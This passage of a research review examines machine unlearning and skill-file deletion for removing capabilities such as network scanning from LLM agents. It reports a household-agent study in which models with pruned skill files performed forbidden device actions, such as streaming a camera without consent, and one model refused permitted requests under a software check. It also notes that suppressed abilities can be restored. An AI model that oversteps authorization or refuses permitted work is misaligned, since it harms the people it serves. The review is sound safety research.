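The WMDP benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Random guessing scores 25%. In Zephyr-7B, the unlearning method RMU lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. Three earlier methods lowered accuracy less on the hazardous questions and far more on MMLU.

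In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the random direction with directions that correspond to recognisable concepts, and found that the choice of direction affects other behaviour. With a direction for truthfulness, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, about as far as with a random one, and its score on a test of truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. With a direction for positive sentiment, the model correctly labelled only 43.9% of negative film reviews, down from 82.5%. A developer who checks only the forget and retain sets could miss changes like these.

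### ToolDelete

The experiments so far all test knowledge that a model shows by answering questions. In *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng and Amiri (2025) tried to remove a model's ability to use particular tools, which is closer to an agent's skill. Some models learn to call programs from training examples that pair a request with the right call. If one of those programs turns out to be insecure, the model's owner may want to remove the model's ability to call it. Cheng and Amiri argue that deleting the program from the list of tools in the prompt is not enough, because the model may still call it using what it learned in training.

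The unlearning method ToolDelete has three aims. The model should contain no more knowledge of the forgotten tools than it did before tool-use training. It should use the remaining tools as well as it did before unlearning, and it should keep general abilities such as reasoning and following instructions.

For the first aim, Cheng and Amiri give the requests that call for the forgotten tools to an earlier version of the model, saved before any tool training, and record its answers. They then train the current model to give those answers instead of the correct calls. One variant (SFT) trains on the answers directly, and another (DPO) trains the model to prefer them to the correct calls. Both give the model a definite answer to imitate, so training does not diverge as gradient ascent does. For the second aim, the training also includes examples for the remaining tools.

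In the third step, Cheng and Amiri take the weights of the version without tool training and subtract the random weights a language model has before training. They add a fraction of this difference to the new model's weights to reinforce what it learned in general training.

The main test used ToolAlpaca, a model with seven billion weights that had learned 495 tools from 3,975 examples. Cheng and Amiri removed a random 20% of the tools, then scored the model on tasks that depend on the removed tools, tasks that depend on the remaining ones, and general tests.

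| Model | Forgotten tools | Remaining tools | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.7 | 73.1 | 24.1 |
| Retrained without the forgotten tools | 38.5 | 71.8 | 21.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 34.6 | 51.4 | 14.5 |
| NPO | 30.1 | 66.9 | 19.2 |
| ToolDelete (SFT) | 30.5 | 72.1 | 23.6 |
| ToolDelete (DPO) | 28.7 | 75.1 | 23.1 |

ToolDelete does better than NPO almost entirely because it preserves more of the model's other abilities. The DPO variant's lead on the remaining tools is uncertain because the paper also gives that score as 73.3. Each part of the method contributes to its own aim. When Cheng and Amiri left out the training on replacement answers, the SFT variant scored 65.3 on the forgotten tools. Without the examples for other tools, its score on those tools fell to 40.2, and without the arithmetic step, its general score fell to 17.5. On average, ToolDelete took about a quarter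 as long as retraining.

The retrained model scored 38.5 on tools it had never trained on, about half the original score, presumably because a model that has learned hundreds of tools can often guess how to call another. ToolDelete scored 28.7, so by the standard of exact unlearning it removed too much. A company that wants the tool gone would welcome the lower score, and might worry more that the model still scored as high as 28.7. On a second model, ToolLLaMA, the DPO variant scored 38.7, closer to the retrained model's 42.3.

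Cheng and Amiri also ran a membership inference attack, which tries to detect whether a model was trained on particular data. They had GPT-4 write new requests for each tool so that the attack would not depend on the wording of the training examples. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the attack's detection rate was 14% after ToolDelete, 15% for the retrained model, and 21% after gradient ascent.

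### How far a tool resembles a skill

As with a skill, a model has not unlearned a tool if it words the call differently but still completes the task. Tests therefore have to use new tasks, as the GPT-4 requests do.

But Cheng and Amiri, unlike the company, knew which examples had taught each tool and had a version of the model from before that training. The office agent's knowledge of scanning came from general training, mixed with everything else, and no earlier version has knowledge of networks without knowledge of scanning. ToolDelete can run without some of this material. It worked about as well with examples written by GPT-4, and even with replacement answers from a model with random weights. The company would still have no reference for how well an agent without the skill should perform.

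A tool is also narrower than a skill. It has a name and a fixed set of inputs, while a skill is a way of reaching a result, often by several routes. If the office agent forgot how to call one scanning program, it could call another or write a short script. It could also read the forgotten program's manual, or a new copy of network-check, and follow the instructions. Agentic Tool Unlearning, a method by Chen and colleagues, has a similar name but addresses a different problem. It trains an agent not to look up forgotten facts with its tools, and leaves its ability to use them intact.

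### Suppression and removal

A model can score low on the forget set because unlearning removed the ability or only suppressed it. After removal, the weights hold no more of the ability than those of a model that never learned it. Suppression leaves the ability in the weights, but something else in them stops the model from showing it. Shankar and colleagues add a level in between, where the internal trace of the ability is weaker but still partly recoverable.

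The usual objective does not distinguish between them. Suppose the office agent's model has a third number, c, which starts at zero and acts as a brake, so that the scanning score is a + b − c. Unlearning could make the agent worse at scanning by lowering b from 3 to −1, or by leaving b at 3 and raising c from 0 to 4. Both changes cut the scanning score by 4, leave fault-finding alone and add the same amount to the penalty for moving the weights, so J has the same value in both cases. But in the second case, setting c back to zero restores the whole ability. If c also had a stronger effect on the score than b, a smaller change to c would be enough, so minimising J would favour raising c.

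Real networks can suppress a capability in many ways. RMU doesn't change any layer after the chosen one, so any knowledge stored there remains, although the model may no longer be able to use it. Evidence from inside the model is mixed on whether unlearning removes knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* found that simple classifiers trained on the activations of RMU models could recover the answers only slightly better than chance. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that unlearning mostly changes the directions in which activations vary most and leaves the minor ones unchanged. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods suppress the output but leave the knowledge in the internal representations.

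In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning that looks perfect in a model's outputs actually removes the capability. They trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned the language much faster. A second experiment, with multiplication and division, gave the same result.

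ToolDelete uses the same kind of training, since it teaches a model to copy the answers of a version that never learned the tools. It also measures knowledge of a tool by what the model produces when prompted, so its low scores could reflect suppression rather than removal. Cheng and Amiri leave tests against a determined adversary to later work. Shankar and colleagues conclude that none of the gradient-based methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting, which they define as producing a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

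Suppression may still be enough for some purposes. Shankar and colleagues consider it adequate against people who can only send prompts and who do not search hard for a way around it. That describes most of the company's employees, but not an intruder with time to try thousands of prompts or anyone who has downloaded the weights.

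## How precisely each method hits its target

Precision is how closely an edit matches the capability someone meant to remove. An edit can miss by leaving part of that capability in place or by including material that serves another purpose. Precision is different from damage, which is the loss of abilities outside the target. If the company built a forget set only from scanning texts, unlearning them could still make the office agent worse at fault-finding, because both abilities use the same weights. If it deleted the wrong folder, it would miss the target completely but might not harm anything that anyone uses.

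### Cutting text exactly

An edit to a skill file can remove a single clause. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) describes a program that divides a skill into units, such as list items and scripts, then deletes chosen units and leaves the rest unchanged byte for byte. The program also records which units depend on others, so that it doesn't delete a script that a remaining instruction calls. With a tool like this, the company could delete the part of network-check on probing ports and keep the report template.

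Finding out which units matter takes far more work. Deleting one unit at a time can miss important ones, because if two units give the same advice, deleting either barely changes the score and both look worthless. Li and colleagues instead build the file up in many different orders and average the gain in score from adding each unit, which is a version of the Shapley value from game theory. For a file of 50 units, with ten orders, 40 tasks and two ways of blanking out text, the full measurement takes 2 × 10 × 51 × 40 = 40,800 agent runs. Their shortcuts reduce this more than tenfold.

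Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillShapley*, found that removing one step at a time from SkillsBench files produced many ties, while removing the steps with the highest Shapley values clearly lowered performance. They also found that the effects of different steps mostly add up, so duplicated advice may be less of a problem in practice than in theory.

### One capability, several files

Li and colleagues report that 64 of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench come with more than one skill file, and 21 come with at least four. The office agent's library could easily be similar. Suppose scanning for weaknesses takes four steps, and three other skill files that the IT department wrote for ordinary work happen to cover some of those steps.

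| Skill file | Find machines | Find open ports | Identify software | Match known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| network-check | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| asset-inventory | yes | no | yes | no |
| firewall-review | no | yes | no | no |
| patch-report | no | no | no | yes |

If the company deletes network-check, the other three files still cover every step.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Composer*, formalise this overlap for the opposite purpose, choosing which skills to install. Let C(s) be the set of elementary capabilities that skill s provides, and D the set that a task needs. A library covers the task if

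D ⊆ ∪ C(s), taken over every skill s in the library

The company can break the coverage only by picking one element of D and deleting every file that provides it. It could delete network-check and firewall-review, or network-check and patch-report. Either way, it loses a file that it wrote for a different job.

Breaking the coverage may still not remove the ability. Chen and colleagues tried their method on a request for a program that charts sales figures from a spreadsheet. They broke the request into seven requirements, one of which was instructions for running the program. None of the 24 candidate skills covered that requirement, so the agent wrote the instructions itself. The office agent might fill a gap left by deletion in the same way.

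The administrator also has to find the relevant files, and cannot rely on their names. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, analysed 1.43 million public skills and found that 58.73% share a name with at least one other, nearly always one with different contents. Searching for matching text is a better way to find copies. Sha and colleagues found near-duplicates for 11.5% of the skills in their collection, including a skill for making presentations that appears in 41 repositories. But a text search would not match two files that people wrote independently for the same task. For example, AgentSecOps' *recon-nmap* and skills.sh's *network-scan-nmap* both contain instructions for scanning networks with the program Nmap, but in different words.

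Skill files can also depend on each other. Jia and colleagues found that 8.92% of skills depend directly on another skill, usually without declaring it in the header. Among skills with dependencies of any kind, about 30% lead to a group of files that refer to one another in a loop. For example, a skill for searching Microsoft Defender's security data relies on a second skill for designing detection rules, which is linked with two more. Removing one file from such a group may require changing all the others.

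### One file, several capabilities

The description of the recon-nmap skill file lists six uses: finding the devices on a network, identifying their services, detecting vulnerabilities, mapping firewall rules, scanning for compliance, and checking that parts of the network that should be separate are. A company that deletes the file because of vulnerability detection also loses the written procedure for the other five uses.

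Deleting the recon-nmap file also removes a safeguard. The file's first step is to confirm written permission for the scan, check which addresses it may cover, and note any machines to leave alone. An agent that knows how to use Nmap without the file could still scan, but would no longer have the instruction to get permission first. For a company worried about misuse, that could be worse than keeping the file.

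Dividing the file into smaller parts would not solve this, because legitimate and hostile scanning involve much the same actions. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes scanning as the first stage of a network intrusion. The software company Red Hat teaches it to administrators starting a new job, who need to know what is on the network, and warns them that their employer might mistake it for an attack.

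### Describing an ability with examples

Because a model's weights have no scanning folder to delete, a developer has to define scanning through a set of examples, called the forget set, and rely on training to generalise from them to the whole ability.

Developers can use different data to define the same target. For hazardous biology, the WMDP benchmark comes with a corpus of related texts. *EvoMU* (2026) instead uses the benchmark's biology questions as the forget set, then measures forgetting by accuracy on the biology questions. A lower score could mean that the model lost knowledge of the subject, or only that it lost the ability to answer those questions.

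Unlearning can generalise too little or too much from the examples it is given. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods designed for a complete list of the bad examples failed badly when the researchers knew only some of them. They also cite work in which a model trained to unlearn the steps for theft may also lose the steps for making a bomb, even though the forget set never mentioned bombs. They accept that a partial set of examples doesn't uniquely specify a behaviour. A hundred texts about scanning with Nmap are equally good examples of scanning, of using Nmap, and of network security in general.

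### The case against calling it unlearning

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning". They start from the classical definition, which uses an exactly listed forget set and a retrained model for comparison.

A request to forget an ability includes no such list. If a developer wants a model to forget how to help with bombs, someone has to decide whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. Similarly, if a model is supposed to forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it can still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

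Yoon and colleagues argue next that the training data cannot settle such questions, because the answer depends on what the model is for and what its owner wants to prevent. Even a developer who maps related facts in a graph has to decide how far the forgetting should spread along the links. They conclude that an unlearning request is a policy about what the model should do, and that unlearning succeeds if the model follows that policy.

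Yoon and colleagues call a competence a "derived capability" if a model plausibly gained it from certain data and it extends beyond the examples in that data. Suppose a developer trains a model on worked mathematics solutions that it had no right to use, and later has to remove their influence. The model could refuse every question in that dataset and still be better at mathematics than if it had never been trained on the solutions. If a model retrained without them lacked that improvement, true unlearning would have to remove it too, however useful it was.

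So a model's failure to answer questions drawn from the data is not enough to show unlearning, nor is it necessary, since a retrained model might answer some of them using other sources. Yoon and colleagues would therefore reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting the influence of listed data, and call methods with other aims by names such as suppression, editing or refusal. Anyone claiming unlearning should test the model on new tasks that the data could have helped with, and compare it with a retrained model or the best available substitute.

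Triantafillou and colleagues would call this operation unlearning, but the point about policy holds whatever the name. The company would have to decide whether "scanning" includes checking that one server is on, listing the company's machines, or explaining a scan report that an employee pastes in. It could not answer these questions by reading more of the model's training data.

### Why safety may need a different standard

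The best reply is that a safety team needs to reduce the ability, whether or not the resulting model resembles a retrained one. A retrained model might still be able to scan the network, in which case the company would gain nothing by matching it.

Some efficient unlearning methods may also be unable to match retraining. According to *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), the efficient methods it calls "local" cannot match it in general, because their results depend on the order of the model's training stages. A safety team that required a match would reject methods for a reason that has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

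Yoon and colleagues agree that reducing dangerous abilities is worthwhile, and that preventing disclosure is often enough when the aim is only to control what a model outputs. They object to using one word for both aims. So the reply successfully defends the goal, but it makes the choice of policy matter more. Without a retrained model for comparison, the only standard is a description of the ability and a test for it, and someone has to write both. Derived abilities also matter, because a model that fails every question in its forget set is still dangerous if it can scan an unfamiliar network.

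### The WMDP corpus check

WMDP is the usual test for this kind of removal, and researchers have examined how well its examples match its questions. Its 3,668 questions include 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry (*ICCU*, 2026). *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) describes the biology questions as derived from PubMed papers and the cybersecurity questions as based on security concepts and GitHub passages. One might therefore expect a forget corpus of such texts to contain most of the answers.

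In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) searched the benchmark's forget corpus for keywords from the correct answer to each question. They defined keywords as words of at least seven letters, excluding very common ones. The corpus contained at least one keyword for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

Many of the matches were coincidences. Hu and colleagues read the first five cybersecurity questions with a match and judged that only one match reflected shared knowledge. That question concerned a command in a security-testing tool, and the corpus showed the same command with a different option. In another question, the answer about Windows passwords contained the word "special", which the search matched to "specially" in a document about attacking the memory of Android graphics chips. A third question asked for the output of a short program,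 which no document in the corpus could have taught because a model has to work it out by following the code.

Hu and colleagues estimate from this that the corpus teaches the answers to roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. The estimate is weak because one-fifth of 46.1% is about 9%, which is below that range, and with one genuine match in five, the true share of genuine matches could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The 46.1% may not be the upper bound they call it, since the search ignored short words such as "port" and a document can teach an answer without using any of its words. They also did not read any of the biology matches. The check does show that nobody can assume the corpus covers the test.

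A method that removes only what the corpus contains should then have little effect on the cybersecurity score. SHRED, the unlearning method that Hu and colleagues propose, is close to such a method. In each forget text, it lowers the probability of the least predictable words, which tend to carry the specific information, and trains the model to keep its predictions for the other words unchanged. It reduced cybersecurity accuracy by only about three to five points.

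RMU, which acts on the model's activations, cut the same score by 15.8 points. If the corpus covered 15% of the questions and the model originally knew all of those answers, reducing it to guessing on them would lower the total score by about 11 points (0.15 × 75). If that estimate is roughly right, RMU must also have affected answers to questions the corpus never covered. Hu and colleagues think it disrupts reasoning about the whole subject, wherever the model learned it.

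Unlearning that reaches beyond the corpus helps someone who wants the ability gone. It also makes the score harder to interpret, because a large drop can come from removing knowledge or from making the model generally unreliable on the subject. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to guessing, without changing the weights, by redirecting activations while the model ran.

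### Exact text against approximate ability

An administrator who deletes a skill file can list every word removed, but can't tell from that list whether the agent can still scan. With unlearning, a developer can target the scanning ability itself and measure whether the agent got worse at it, but can't list what the model lost. How precisely unlearning targets the ability depends on how well the forget set represents it.

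To delete skill files more precisely, the administrator has to search the library by function as well as by name, follow the links between files, and then test the agent with the relevant files removed. For more precise unlearning, the developer needs a forget set that covers several ways to get the same result, such as different scanning programs and home-made scripts, and test tasks that share no wording with that set.

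Some targets suit one method much better than the other. If the working exploit for the company's door-access system exists only in one folder, deleting that folder removes almost all of the dangerous ability and little else. General knowledge of network scanning has no such file, and to make a model unlearn it, a developer has to decide what counts as scanning before collecting examples.

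## Damage to related abilities

Collateral damage is the measured loss of abilities or safeguards that were meant to stay. If the company removes network scanning from the office agent, it still wants the agent to find faults and to ask for permission wherever it did before. Damage to an ability is the drop in the agent's score on the same tasks after the removal, and damage to a safeguard is the increase in forbidden actions the agent takes when a tester gives it the chance.

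Deleting a skill file does not change the model's weights, so it harms other abilities only if they also relied on the deleted text or scripts. Safeguards are more likely to be lost, because a rule such as recon-nmap's requirement for written permission may exist only in the file.

### Rules that disappear with the instructions

*Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (Zhan, Ma and Haddadi, 2026) studies this risk in agents that control household devices. It focuses on routine maintenance, in which a team moves its agent to a newer model, finds that the model does just as well without many of the instructions in a skill file, and deletes them to save tokens.

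One of their files governs a living-room camera. Some of its 40 clauses explain how to start a video stream and send it to a phone. Others allow this only if the requester is an administrator of the camera and everyone in the household has consented within the past 90 days and not withdrawn that consent. A capable model can start the stream without instructions, so the how-to clauses are redundant. But if everyone has consented in every test, deleting the consent rule doesn't change any result either, so the rule also looks redundant.

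Running more tests of the same kind would not help. If every test request meets the condition, an agent with the rule and an agent without it can behave identically. No statistic calculated from those tests could then distinguish the two agents, even if they differ on the first request that does not meet the condition.

Zhan and colleagues therefore built matched tests. Each set starts with a permitted request and adds three forbidden versions, each of which changes one fact but keeps the action, target and settings the same. For the camera, the request is always to stream the living room to the same registered phone. In one forbidden version, the requester is no longer an administrator. In another, a resident withdrew consent six days earlier. In the third, the camera policy has changed since the requester agreed to it.

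The experiment covered twelve skill bundles for devices such as door locks, microphones and water heaters. Each bundle contained a skill file with its own policy and tests. The four models were GPT-5.6-sol, Grok-4.6, Gemma4:31b and Qwen3.8:27b. An automatic procedure pruned each file separately for each model, deleting a clause if the agent's completion rate on permitted tasks without it stayed within 10 percentage points of the rate with the full file. This removed 94.5% to 97.9% of the clauses, depending on the model, and left 31 of the 48 pruned files with no clauses.

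The study has 2,592 test cells, each run once. Of these, 288 compared the full file with no file on permitted requests. The other 2,304 presented all four versions of each request to each model three times under each of the four conditions in the table. Each model therefore received 108 forbidden requests per condition. The table shows how many ended in the forbidden action.

| Model | Full file | Pruned file | Pruned, with conditions put back as text | Pruned, with conditions checked by software |
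|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.6 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma4:31b | 36 | 108 | 28 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8:27b | 2 | 56 | 1 | 0 |

After pruning, all four models stayed within the 10-point margin on permitted requests, so a team that tested only permitted requests would have approved every deletion. But all twelve bundles now produced forbidden actions, up from six with the full files. GPT-5.6-sol still avoided more than half of the forbidden actions without the deleted rules. Gemma4:31b carried out every forbidden request, but it had already carried out a third of them with the full file, so written rules are a weak safeguard for that model.

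In the last column, the conditions are removed from the text that the model reads, and a separate program checks them just before the device acts, using the same facts. This stopped every forbidden action, but it also reduced the number of permitted requests that GPT-5.6-sol completed, from 34 of 36 with the full file to 27. In the nine failures, the model did not propose the permitted action, usually because it refused. The program did not block any permitted actions.

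Zhan and colleagues then combined the software check with a statement of the agent's responsibilities in the prompt. This prevented all the forbidden actions and kept every model within the margin, although one more failure would have put GPT-5.6-sol outside it. A stricter version of the check rejected eight permitted exports of household data because the models had filled in an optional setting that the recorded permission did not include.

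The homes were simulated, except in a small trial with a real camera, where agents with the pruned file again opened the stream without authorization. An agent can also bypass the software check if it can reach the device by another route.

These agents kept their tools after the pruning. The office agent would also keep its scanning program if the company deleted only network-check. If that file had told the agent not to scan certain fragile machines during working hours, a matched test would make the same scan request at night and at midday. The missing rule would matter much less if the company also removed the scanning program.

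### Why damage spreads through the weights

Unlearning can damage abilities unrelated to any skill file, because the same parts of a network serve several skills. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) examined a model with two billion weights at the level of neurons, the units whose activations make up a layer's output. Two neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords and brackets also responded to numbers. They then tried an earlier method that deletes the neurons most important to a skill. When they used it to remove programming and keep mathematics, deleting only 0.01% of the neurons reduced the output to nonsense.

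*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses linear algebra to show when a change to a model can avoid damaging related abilities. Its method, UUE, inserts a small matrix E after certain layers, which turns an activation h into h + Eh. The edit doesn't affect how the model processes a text it should keep if Eh = 0 for all the text's activations.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and texts about fault-finding always produce activations of the form (x, 0). To leave these activations unchanged, E must depend only on the second number. It can then alter the activation (3, 1) from a text about scanning, but not (3, 0), because any change to (3, 0) would also affect fault-finding. In a real model, the texts to keep use almost every direction to some extent, so UUE allows changes along the directions they use least. This protects those texts only approximately,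 and it may not protect abilities missing from the sample of texts.

The subject matter can also make some damage unavoidable. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) cites the argument that a model can rebuild a removed ability from harmless pieces of knowledge, so a thorough removal has to take those pieces too. For example, a model that knew nothing about open ports could not scan a network or explain why a printer is unreachable. Other damage is incidental. Unlearning one researcher's work may suppress another's unrelated work because the two names often appear in the same documents.

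Repeated unlearning increases the damage. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026), performing five unlearning tasks in sequence on the TOFU benchmark of invented authors reduced the model's usefulness more than performing each on a fresh copy, at a similar level of forgetting. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* reports a test of ten rounds on models with one and three billion weights. By the end, half of the 16 combinations of method and model size scored zero on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness.

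### Target and general scores together

Li and colleagues proposed two ways to suppress a whole skill without training. Both act while the model runs and leave the weights unchanged, so the skill remains and anyone who controls the software can switch it back on.

Neuron Adjust first records the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's response to examples of the skill to forget, and does the same for the skill to keep. If a neuron's value while the model runs is more typical of the skill to forget, the method may convert it to the scale of the skill to keep and reflect it about that skill's mean. The better the value fits the skill to forget compared with the skill to keep, the more likely this change is. Suppose the method is meant to remove programming and keep mathematics, and a neuron averages 4 on programming, with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 on mathematics, with a standard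 deviation of 2. A value of 5 is one standard deviation above the programming mean. The corresponding value for mathematics is 2, which becomes −2 after reflection.

Requests that use the same skill produce similar patterns of activation across many neurons. Key Space Detection therefore draws a box around the patterns from the forget set, extending a chosen number of standard deviations from each neuron's mean. If a request's pattern falls inside the box, the method replaces the model's output with "Your query is not valid." All other requests get exactly the same answers as before.

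Li and colleagues tested both methods on models with 2 billion to 70 billion weights. On most tasks, Key Space Detection reduced the target skill by over 80% relative to its original level, and other skills and general knowledge by less than 10%. The table compares its results on the largest model with those of two methods from 2026. MMLU is a broad exam of general knowledge, and the hazardous questions come from the WMDP benchmark.

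| Method | Model | Target | Target score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key Space Detection | Llama-3-70B | School mathematics | 47.5 → 8.1 | 64.9 → 64.8 |
| Key Space Detection | Llama-3-70B | Python programming | 61.1 → 0.5 | 64.9 → 64.8 |
| UUE | Yi-34B | Hazardous biology | 75.3 → 45.2 | 72.6 → 71.0 |
| UUE | Yi-34B | Hazardous cybersecurity | 49.7 → 27.4 | 72.6 → 71.0 |
| UUE | Zephyr-7B | Hazardous biology | 64.5 → 37.0 | 60.8 → 48.7 |
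| UUE | Zephyr-7B | Hazardous cybersecurity | 44.5 → 33.8 | 60.8 → 48.7 |
| Gated redirection | Zephyr-7B | Hazardous cybersecurity | 43.1 → 26.5 | 58.9 → 58.1 |

Key Space Detection and gated redirection reduce MMLU scores only slightly because they include a step that recognises relevant requests and leaves the others alone. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* reports that applying a single redirection to every input, without this step, reduced a one-billion-parameter model's usefulness score to zero.

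Even with that step, harmless requests can fall inside the box. For example, a box drawn around requests to write Python code might also catch a request to explain an error message, and this would not show up in an MMLU score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may degrade abilities they did not identify, and that removing one skill while keeping another that depends on it needs finer analysis. In a test with seven languages, using Neuron Adjust to suppress German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also made the model significantly worse at one or more of the other languages. Key Space Detection separated the languages better.

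UUE lowered the 34-billion-weight model's MMLU score by 1.6 points and the seven-billion-weight model's by 12.1. These are only two models, from different families, which is too little evidence to conclude that larger models lose less. General scores are hard to compare between papers. Wang and colleagues measured 42.4% on MMLU for Zephyr-7B after applying RMU, the method that misdirects a model's activations. The paper that introduced RMU reported 57.1%. Wang and colleagues say they focused on MMLU topics close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, which may explain part of the gap.

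### What a general average hides

MMLU covers 57 subjects. If each counts equally, a 20-point loss in one lowers a model's average by 20/57, or 0.35 points, and a one-point drop in the average could come from a 57-point loss in a single subject. Some papers, including *ICCU*, instead pool all of the roughly 14,000 questions, so subjects with more questions count for more. A 20-point loss in a subject with 100 questions would then lower the average by only 0.14 points.

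Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, looked for such hidden losses. They had GPT-5.2 write 100 harmless questions on topics close to WMDP's biology questions and 100 on topics close to its cybersecurity questions. A human expert checked the cybersecurity set, but only language models checked the biology set. Each question has four answer options, so guessing scores about 25%. In the table, ELM is an unlearning method that makes a model less likely to use words typical of an expert on the subject, and NPO is negative preference optimization.

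| Model and method | Target | Target score | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, related subjects | Harmless questions near the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | Biology | 65.9 → 31.7 | 58.7 → 57.6 | 72.0 → 69.2 | 98 → 47 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | Cybersecurity | 41.8 → 30.4 | 58.7 → 57.6 | 56.5 → 52.0 | 96 → 46 |
| Llama-3-8B, ELM | Cybersecurity | 44.4 → 30.2 | 60.1 → 53.9 | 55.5 → 51.5 | 97 → 38 |
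| Llama-3-8B, NPO | Cybersecurity | 44.4 → 36.2 | 60.1 → 49.0 | 55.5 → 42.5 | 97 → 77 |

RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score by about one point on MMLU and three on MMLU's biology subjects, but by 51 points on harmless questions near the target. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about ten points, far too small to explain the drop. The MMLU average can even rank methods in the wrong order for damage to related abilities. ELM lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score by six points and NPO lowered it by 11, but on the nearby questions ELM lowered the score by 59 points and NPO by 20. NPO also removed less of the target knowledge.

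The original models answered nearly all of the harmless questions correctly, so these were probably easier than the WMDP questions, despite being written at an expert level. GPT-5.2 also had instructions to imitate the style of the WMDP questions, so some of the loss may come from the wording rather than the subject. A company would still have a problem, because an administrator's question about securing a server may well sound like an attacker's.

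### How damage changes with distance

Rinberg and colleagues measured damage as a function of distance from the target. They took 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions, found related Wikipedia articles for each, and had a language model write questions from those articles, 352,961 in all. Their measure is

R(x) = average over topics at distance x of (score before unlearning − score after)

Distance here means how dissimilar two articles are, as measured by a model that represents texts as lists of numbers. With eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B, the damage was greatest near the target and generally decreased with distance, but some methods caused large losses even on distant topics. Tests of one or two of the methods on three other models, with up to 34 billion weights, showed a very similar relationship between damage and distance.

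Scores on the original WMDP questions fell much further than scores on differently worded questions about almost the same topics. This seems to conflict with the large losses that Diamant and colleagues found close to the target. The damage may depend on wording as well as meaning, which would explain both results, because the questions by Diamant and colleagues imitate WMDP and those by Rinberg and colleagues do not.

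Other measurements show damage to abilities close to the target. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) tested 12 methods on models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights, using hazardous texts, harmless texts from the same field, and general Wikipedia text. It measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. In Llama-3.1-8B, RMU raised perplexity about 10,000-fold on the hazardous texts and about 100-fold on the harmless texts from the same field. It had no visible effect on the Wikipedia text, so a developer who used only that text as a control would have missed the damage.

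Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, found that some damage extends to unrelated subjects. They built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, drawn from ten topics, and unlearned each set separately. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by 9.3 points on questions about the forgotten passages, 3.6 points on other passages from the same topic, and 2.9 points on passages from other topics. Gradient ascent is a crude method, and two others changed the model much less, but their damage was also greatest on the forgotten passages and smallest on other topics.

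General exams can also miss failures in ordinary conversation. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) gives examples of everyday questions that a model answered well before unlearning but badly afterward. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, one unlearned model just repeated the word "here". The researchers selected these examples for their bad answers, so they don't show how common such failures are.

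### Foreseeing the damage

An administrator can foresee much of the damage from deleting a skill file by reading it first. Zhan and colleagues had people label each clause as an instruction for a task or a condition for acting, and the company could do the same with network-check. The administrator would also need to find any other skill files that refer to it, including those that do not declare the dependency. Reading shows which rules are at risk, but not how often the agent would break them without the text. In the household study, that ranged from 43 to 108 times in 108 requests. The administrator can, however, use each rule to decide what to test. For example, a rule about working hours can be tested by making the same request at two different times.

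Unlearning does not come with a list of the abilities it affects. Su and colleagues tried to predict the damage beforehand from the texts alone, using features such as how similar in meaning the forget set and the test passages are. For Llama-3.1-8B with gradient ascent, their best predictor explained 82% of the variation in damage on topics that were not in its training data, and the best result on a further held-out topic was 71%. To train the predictors, they first had to unlearn 90 forget sets and measure the results. Such a predictor also estimates damage only on the texts it is given. Su and colleagues therefore recommend it as an early warning, not as a replacement for testing the finished model.

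The results on distance suggest testing most heavily the abilities closest to the one being removed. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that performance degrades most on the retained examples whose activations are closest to those of the forget set, and proposes training on these examples more often during unlearning to protect them. For the office agent, the closest abilities would include reading scan reports, checking firewall rules and finding out why a machine is unreachable. The company should score each of these separately before and after unlearning, because an average could hide a serious loss in any one of them.

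## How a removed capability comes back

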